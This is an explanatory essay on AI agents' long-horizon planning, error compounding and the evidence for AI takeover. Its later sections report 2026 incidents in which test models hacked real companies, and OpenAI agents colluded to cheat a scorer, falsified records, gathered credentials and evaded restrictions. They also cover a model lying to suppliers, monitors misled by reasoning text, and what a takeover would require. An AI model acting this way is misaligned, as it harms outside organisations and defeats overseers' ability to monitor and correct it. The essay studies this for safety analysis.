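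Some planning ability could come from text. People have written down an enormous number of plans and accounts of how they went wrong, in campaign histories, project logs, manuals and arguments between engineers. A model predicting the next line of such a record does better if it tracks what the people in it are trying to achieve. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* suggests that because people can use language to describe their own thinking, a model that imitates a limited amount of text might also pick up the patterns of thought that produced it. The post calls this speculative and concedes that imitation is a hard way to learn. For example, someone who only watches a chess master's games sees few of the positions that a beginner's mistakes lead to, and so learns little about how to get out of them.

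Reinforcement learning fills some of that gap, because the model attempts the task itself and encounters its own mistakes. If the reward depends on the final result of a long task, training encourages the model to divide up the work, check it and change course. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a shift in reasoning models from carrying out procedures to strategic planning. The obvious difficulty is getting enough scored attempts. A coding task that takes an agent an hour can produce thousands in a day if enough copies run at once, but a year-long negotiation produces only one result at the end of the year, and people may disagree about whether it was a success.

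The argument therefore depends on skills transferring from one domain to others. For example, a model might learn from code to notice when something has gone wrong, which is useful in almost any project, and apply that skill to everything else. There is some evidence that models are learning this skill. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs, they found that a newer agent adapted to its mistakes much better than an older GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

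The AI Futures Project's defence of superexponential growth relies on a similar transfer of ability, from shorter projects to longer ones. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that this view is common. A reader of the post objected that people do not work this way, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks cannot automatically guide a million-line project over several years.

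The objection gives good reason to doubt that general planning ability emerges "automatically" from scaling. Senior programmers have usually seen early decisions cause trouble years later, and a model trained on tasks lasting a few weeks gets no such experience. However, junior programmers do become senior ones, and a model can read about far more projects than anyone could work on. A central part of the disagreement is whether reading about the consequences of decisions is an adequate substitute for living with them.

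### Compounding errors

Long plans also need reliable execution. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and never repairs a mistake, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at which overall success is 50% |
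|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Yann LeCun uses this arithmetic to argue against language models. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that every new token carries some chance of leaving the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying within it falls exponentially. He calls the independence of these errors "a very strong assumption", but he repeated the conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

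Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step would look trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but it extends the agent's horizon from 69 steps to 138. On this model, METR's long-run trend requires only that the error rate halve every seven months.

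The formula is consistent with both views. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun* calls halving the error rate an outstanding feat that merely doubles the length of coherent text, while Sinha and colleagues treat the same doubling as good news. They disagree about how often developers can halve the error rate. Developers have done so many times on METR's tasks, but in other kinds of work the error rate may have a floor. If one step in a thousand needs a kind of judgement that models never learn in training, the horizon cannot exceed 693 steps, however reliable the other 999 become.

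#### Repairing mistakes

Brando Miranda, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, accepts the formula in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) but notes that it assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Real agents can break the last assumption by running a test, seeing it fail and trying again.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do harm, only the rest count:

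$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-r)}$$

An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, compared with 69 steps if it repaired none. This is the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes. But the agent can only repair mistakes it notices. A compiler or proof checker reports errors immediately, while an agent may not discover for months that it hired the wrong person or insulted an ally.

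Models can also make more mistakes when their earlier ones remain in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning, because each prompt specifies the next step. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation. Increasing model size did not eliminate this further drop. Models trained to continue text plausibly seem to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

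When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, earlier mistakes did not affect them, even when every previous answer was wrong. In a version of the task where models had to handle many words at once, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5 never repaired an error, this would imply an error rate of about one in 9,800 steps.

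These results seriously weaken the claim that compounding errors doom language models. They are much weaker evidence about planning, because the experimenters supplied the plan. LeCun's separate argument about planning is that a model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token and so cannot think harder about harder problems. This argument applies less to reasoning models, which write more tokens when a problem is hard, although in Apple's puzzle experiments they wrote fewer as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed.

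### Ord's half-life

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task by treating it as two eight-hour ones? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answers with a version of the same arithmetic. Ord supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

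$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length roughly four years after reaching 50%. The good fit suggested to Ord that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. METR's human testers did not fit the model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours under a constant failure rate, but their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%.

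In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's version adds an exponent:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares agents and humans with the same 50% horizon.

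| Length of task | Constant failure rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low $k$ may reflect self-correction, since mistakes are less likely to ruin a long task if the agent can repair them. If so, the evidence for emergent planning is mixed. Agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but $k$ hardly changed as models improved. Newer models failed less often throughout, without becoming more like people in how they handle longer tasks.

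This reading may be wrong, though, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never repairs its errors, and has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, it succeeds at 45% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply 20% success at two hours, but the actual figure is 36%, because nearly all the successes at two hours are on easy tasks. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall over time, even though the rate on each task is constant.

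Ruiqi Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that METR's curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. Under Zhao's assumptions, METR's repeated runs gave no clear evidence that any model becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's first release, the runs suggested that failure becomes more likely, while in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's assumptions are strong, and a proper test would need to observe the same task at several lengths, which METR never does. For now, a curve of success against task length is poor evidence that agents are learning to recover.

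### Planning inside the network

Some researchers look for plans in the model's internal activity instead. A language model produces one token at a time, but it may already represent a word that it will produce later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this planning only if the representation causes the later word and also shapes the words before it. If the later word is "accountant", for example, the representation must lead the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it.

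In tests of Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, planning ability grew with size. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Rhymes are useful for studying planning because a poet needs to know the end of a line before writing its beginning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and compared them with classifiers that used its activity at the next position. The line-break classifiers' advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Such a classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

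Planning ability depends on more than model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a component in Gemma 2 9B that becomes active on words rhyming with "night" and again at the line break, where the model could choose the next rhyme. It is inactive after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar component in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size, did not become active at the line break.

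These experiments are decent evidence that training on text alone produces some looking ahead, and that larger models do more of it. The models looked ahead by one line of verse. This short range may not limit an agent that works for days much, because it can write its plan down and reread it. The experiments test planning inside the model, so they don't measure how good its written plans are.

### Long projects in 2026

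The most impressive evidence for extended planning is finished work. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran throughout, together they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century.

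A century of parallel work is different from a plan a century long, since no chain of steps could last more than 88 hours. A proof checker also changes what reliability means. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, at least one of 10,000 attempts is practically certain to succeed. LeCun told Fridman that generating many candidates and choosing the best is a horribly inefficient way to reason. That may be true, but a company with enough computing power can still do it if it has a reliable way to choose. Without one, someone would have to find about ten good answers among 10,000.

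The agents' share of the strategy is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the agents carried it out, which would still be remarkable. The proof is correct in either case, but that doesn't show whether people or agents planned it.

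The other large examples come from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent ran to over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

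In both rewrites, agents kept hundreds of thousands of lines of code consistent and needed far less human effort than such jobs used to take, so language models don't lose track of every large project. But an engineer stayed in charge both times, and a rewrite is an unusually well-defined job. The old program already determines what the new one should do, and engineers can run the two and compare them. These projects support the idea that planning skill extends to much longer tasks whose results can be checked, but they don't show whether it extends to tasks that nobody can check.

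### Running a business

A small business is a convenient test of planning ability because its owner has to make many simple decisions whose results come later. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried it. But every model had runs that failed. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, then begin behaving irrelevantly and rarely recover. These failures did not correlate with when the model's memory filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

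A later version of the test lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000. It also found that Opus 4.6 had lied to suppliers and promised a refund that it never paid. Anthropic has since replaced that model, and newer ones probably do better. The progress is evidence that planning skill carries over to work with slow feedback, although developers could also train models on a simulation like this, using the final bank balance as a score.

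Selling to real customers proved harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The first version lost money, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and sold metal cubes below cost. By December a second version, with newer models, was mostly profitable. Anthropic partly credited better tools and mandatory procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so people had supplied some of the discipline that the first version lacked.

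Staff could still talk the second version into bad deals. When The Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. People can keep trying new arguments until one works, and the agent gets no error message when it accepts a bad one.

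## AI break-ins during tests and the step from capability to takeover

The earlier steps in the argument rest on measurements, though people dispute what those measurements mean. Nobody has a long series of data for the last step, the claim that advanced AI could take control and would do so. The closest thing to field evidence comes from 2026, when models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

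### What happened

Most of the incidents began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer gives a model a practice target and asks it to retrieve hidden data. The developer wants to know how much damage the model could do, so it leaves off the safeguards included in public versions and relies on isolating the test from the outside world.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three failures of that isolation on 30 July. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no access. Claude Mythos 5 released a malicious package through a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke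 into outsiders' accounts and then stopped. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That case dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar case at Meta, also after a configuration error. Engadget traces Google's incidents to Irregular, a testing contractor that works with all four developers. Anthropic says a single partner built all the tests in its own four cases. One contractor's mistakes may account for many of the incidents, so their number is a poor guide to how often models break out.

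The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

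On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained a limited internet connection during training, when it should have had no live access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model used the connection to ask an outside chatbot questions.

### What the developers concluded about motive

| Incident | Developer's conclusion |
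|---|---|
| Anthropic, four cases | Recklessness and biased reasoning in pursuit of the assigned task |
| Google, three companies | Not misalignment, because the model stopped |
| Meta, one company | None by early August, when it was still investigating |
| OpenAI, July | Misalignment, driven mainly by attempts to cheat on a test |
| OpenAI, September | Misalignment, because the model got round a restriction |

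Anthropic changed its explanation of the attacks between July and September. At first it thought Claude had attacked real targets because the model mistook them for part of a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task's history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

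Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which it calls "biased reasoning". It uses "recklessness" for willingness to keep pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise in the four cases, though it has studied the January case less closely than the others. The assessment leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

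Google's reasoning is weaker. A Google vice president quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* said that the model thought the websites were part of the test, and that it stopped in all three instances. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it continued the attack in most of the runs when Anthropic repeated the test. A model that stops half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of stopping all three times.

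Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like the ones in earlier incidents, and promised a full account later.

OpenAI attributes the July attack to cheating and a refusal to give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR adds that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Some agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic's finding of no concealment and no coordination therefore does not apply to OpenAI.

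### Ability, tendency and power

The break-ins during tests provide a lot of evidence about whether AI systems can break in, some about whether they tend to, and very little about whether they could keep control once people respond.

Models can now find and exploit weaknesses in real systems during long unsupervised runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI's agents also divided up the work among themselves, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This is better evidence of planning among many parties than any puzzle provides. But the planning was also bad, since hundreds of agents spent days attacking a company to get round a check that did not exist, and some obstructed each other's work.

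Tendency depends heavily on training and circumstances. Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents and ran several models through them.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a faulty hacking exercise | Tried to leave its test environment during ordinary coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 30% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0% |

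The newer models behaved better, so models can become more capable without becoming more likely to misuse their abilities. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much worse behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

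All these tendencies concern assigned tasks. Takeover arguments need something further, because a system could break rules to pass a test without seeking power. Yudkowsky and Soares give the theoretical reply that resources help with almost any goal. One observation from July fits this argument. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Other agents noticed and refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

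The agents' power is harder to judge because almost nobody was resisting them. The closest anyone came was in early July, when OpenAI's security staff repaired a service that agents had been misusing, which also wiped the agents' messages. Agents in new tests had a message board working again by 8 July. But the staff did not know that agents were using the service to communicate, so this tells us little about how agents would do against a determined opponent. Once OpenAI understood the situation, it stopped the runs and quarantined the model.

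Stopping an agent can still be slow. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

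A fast halt is useful only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%, because the monitor, like the model, had treated the repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote those statements to mislead the monitor. A model trying to mislead one could write similar statements deliberately, though Anthropic found that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

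California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that they showed "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Hugging Face break-in does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot".

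### What a takeover would need

Unlike a break-in, which can succeed in a few hours, a takeover would have to last. It would also need several things that the incidents tested only slightly or not at all.

| Requirement | What it would involve | The closest the incidents came |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting resources | Computers, money and electricity that their owners cannot withdraw | Agents used other organisations' computers for days; Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number and failed |
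| Survival of shutdown attempts | Copies that keep running after people try to remove them | Agents at OpenAI re-established a message board after a repair |
| Strategy against adapting opponents | Plans that still work when defenders learn about them and change tactics | Agents worked around technical obstacles, mostly with nobody opposing them |
| Long concealment | Months of hiding from people who are searching | Small false entries in some records |
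| A lasting common aim | A goal that continues after the task ends | Agents adopted one another's goals during a test |
| Human cooperation | Officials, workers or soldiers who do what the system wants | One agent proposed writing to a dataset's owner, and another objected |

In several of these rows, the longer the system needs, the more likely it is to fail. The arithmetic is the same as for compounding errors. If defenders have a constant 5% chance each week of discovering and stopping the system, it has about a 7% chance of lasting a year, compared with about 59% if the weekly chance is 1%. A fairly small difference in the quality of monitoring therefore makes a large difference to the result. In practice the weekly chance would change, because defenders learn what to look for and the system might strengthen its position and become harder to stop.

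A system might not need everything listed in the table if people gave it what it lacked. In *AI 2027*, officials give Agent-5 most of its influence because they trust it and fear China. Although that route needs much less hacking than the incidents involved, people would have to place far more trust in the system than any of these models has earned.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that forecasters too easily treat capability as if it were power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system's power depends on what it has access to, and people can limit that power with restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and devices that shut a system down when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no sensible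 organisation gives a system important decisions before it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that pursued its instructions with no regard for the consequences would fail early in that process.

The usual reply is that a system able to plan and do research could acquire power that nobody granted it by finding security flaws, earning money or persuading people to help. People could also lose control without the system seizing anything. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has warned that as AI does more AI research, people may struggle to monitor or direct the work and may lose practical control of it. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today.

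The incidents count against the strongest reading of Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI systems have only the access people give them. Agents obtained access that their developers had deliberately withheld. But they kept it only for days, and it covered some servers and data, far short of power over a company, let alone a country.

The July break-in fairly well supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary controls are valuable. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on the July evaluations. When it replayed the recorded activity through its current system, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay does not cover agents that change their behaviour because someone is watching. The harder question for Narayanan and Kapoor is whether companies will use the controls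 they have. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July repair did not know what this meant.

Companies also give models wide access for good commercial reasons. Once a model has passed review for internal use at OpenAI, staff can let it work with the company's code, messaging system and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that protection then depends more on the model's alignment and less on isolation. The trial period that Narayanan and Kapoor describe does exist, since a model must pass a safety review before each stage. But the takeover warnings of November 2026 concern a superhuman AI researcher, and such a system would be most valuable to a company in the position where its misbehaviour would be hardest to contain.

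### How good is the evidence?

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to assess the experimental evidence systematically. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, from October, covers 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need in order to escape control. Three of its authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote and classed a study as speculative if it failed any of these criteria.

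| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a different goal from the intended one) | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

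These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Replication, which matters a great deal for surviving a shutdown, had only two studies, with opposite results. The verdict on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) becomes "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

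No study in the review did well on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory, and the review suggests that for the most dangerous properties no responsible experiment could. The 2026 incidents accidentally provide some of this missing realism. The review considers it unconfirmed that reward hacking emerges under natural conditions, but OpenAI's agents cheated on a large scale without anyone trying to provoke it. The review could not take this into account because it covers only models available up to mid-2025. It also leaves out the quieter route that OpenAI describes, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI.

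*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, from November, tries to predict failures before they happen. It gives each model a score for misaligned motive $M$, harmful capability $C$ and evasion of monitoring $E$, using 29 tasks in all, and multiplies them:

$$\text{risk score} = M \times C \times E$$

Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them keeps the score low, however capable the model is. The researchers then tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations of each of 20 scenarios. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and got past a monitor.

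Across the 13 models, the risk score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84. With so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the 13 belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. When the researchers compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$). The score is therefore somewhat useful for deciding which models and situations to examine first, but of little use for predicting a particular failure.

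GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it was better at evading the monitor. This supports the view that risk depends on more than capability.

The simulations make the score look somewhat better than it is. The researchers built each scenario from one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion, then calculated its score from the same aspects, so some correlation was likely from the start. In at least one scenario, the instructions told the agent to hide a copy of dangerous code, so a failure there shows that a model will obey a bad instruction, not that it will form a bad plan of its own. The monitor was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model much weaker than current ones. The score also leaves out resources and human resistance, so it measures only ability and tendency.

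The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work. The report came out in February, before any developer had disclosed the incidents. Anthropic's January case had already happened, but nobody had found it yet.

The report also noted that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, and warned that testing could therefore miss dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's cases, models instead mistook real systems for a test and did things they might otherwise have refused to do. February's judgement now seems to underrate AI's ability to break into systems and the ability of agents to work together. The incidents give little reason to revise its view of whether AI could keep what it seizes while people try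 to take it back.

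## Evidence that would separate the two views

AI agents have moved half a million lines of code to a new programming language in 11 days, but they have failed to design any evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Critics and defenders of the takeover forecasts can each explain both results, but they disagree about what comes next, so their positions can be stated as competing predictions.

On the narrow view, AI's gains stay concentrated in checkable tasks that resemble those used in training, while on the general view, planning improves broadly, including in settings that are new or messy, or where people resist. Many people would expect something in between. The general view, if correct, would strengthen the later steps of the takeover argument, though neither view settles whether AI would try to take control.

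| What to observe | If gains stay narrow | If planning becomes general |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen domains | Models do badly until developers train on similar tasks | New models do well at the first attempt |
| Slow feedback | Little progress on projects whose results take months to appear | Progress at roughly the pace seen in coding |
| Opponents who adapt | Agents' plans fail once people change tactics | Agents notice the change and find another way |
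| Less human supervision | Quality drops sharply when the supervising expert leaves | Experts can withdraw from longer and longer projects |
| Progress with computing power held fixed | Engineering gets faster, but progress soon slows for lack of good ideas | Progress keeps accelerating because AI also chooses better ideas |
| Real-world output | Fields with automatic checks speed up and others hardly change | The speed-up spreads to fields without automatic checks |

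Developers can unintentionally spoil the test of unseen domains by training on similar tasks, because a high score would then fit both views. Sarma and colleagues would test whether models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of problems, causal inference, and long multistep work. They add that nobody yet knows how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples.

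No leading company will stop buying chips for an experiment, so researchers mostly have to control for computing power by calculation. METR (2025), in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asks how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. If they would have needed 12 times the older model's compute, and the newer model used three times as much, better algorithms supplied the remaining factor of four. That figure doesn't show whether AI found the better algorithms or people found them with more compute for experiments. Tadepalli made the same objection to the evidence from Anthropic.

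Opponents who adapt matter most for takeover, so a proper test needs people who are trying hard to beat the agent and have time to learn how it behaves. Reporters beat the agent in the newsroom vending machine experiment, which was a very small test of this kind.

### How far a result should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Write $G$ for the general view, $N$ for the narrow view and $E$ for the result of a test:

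$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

The last fraction compares how strongly the two views predicted the result. The numbers below are illustrative, and they assume that one of the two views is true. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and an agent then succeeds at a long project in an unfamiliar field, against people who adapt. If that success had an 80% chance on the general view and a 20% chance on the narrow one, the fraction is 4, and belief in the general view rises to

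$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

| Result | Chance on the general view | Chance on the narrow view | Belief in the general view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The agent fails | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| A model sets a new coding record | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The coding record gives no reason to favor one view over the other, and ten more such records wouldn't either. It can still matter for other questions, such as how soon AI will automate programming.

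People who start with very different estimates may still disagree widely after a good test. Someone who started at 5% would move only to 17% after the agent's success, while someone who started at 95% would move to almost 99%. A second, independent success would raise the lower estimate to 46%. But two tests of the same model are rarely independent, because the same training may explain both results.

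In real disputes, assigning probabilities like the 80% and the 20% is the hard part. When an agent does well in a simulated business, a defender of the general view can attribute the result to transfer, and a critic can answer that developers probably trained the agent on similar simulations. The result is much more useful if both wrote down their probabilities beforehand.

### Where progress has sped up

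Titotal's six curves showed how easily very different forecasts fit the same past data. In April, Epoch AI (2026) used a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, comparing eight curves that ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of each data set and measured how badly it missed the later points, then added the next observation to the early part and repeated the process. The main score was the typical size of the error over the following six months.

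They applied this to four metrics: Epoch's own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model writes machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. The first three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, was the best predictor across those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line was the best predictor on WeirdML.

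All three accelerating metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. This fits the narrow view but is weak evidence for it, because the general view also predicts fast progress in programming and mathematics, and none of the four metrics covers messy work. The three results also overlap, since Epoch's index and the mathematics index share some problems.

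WeirdML doesn't fit the pattern, because a program scores it too. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such tight limits. If so, the gains may be limited to checkable tasks whose conditions resemble training. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

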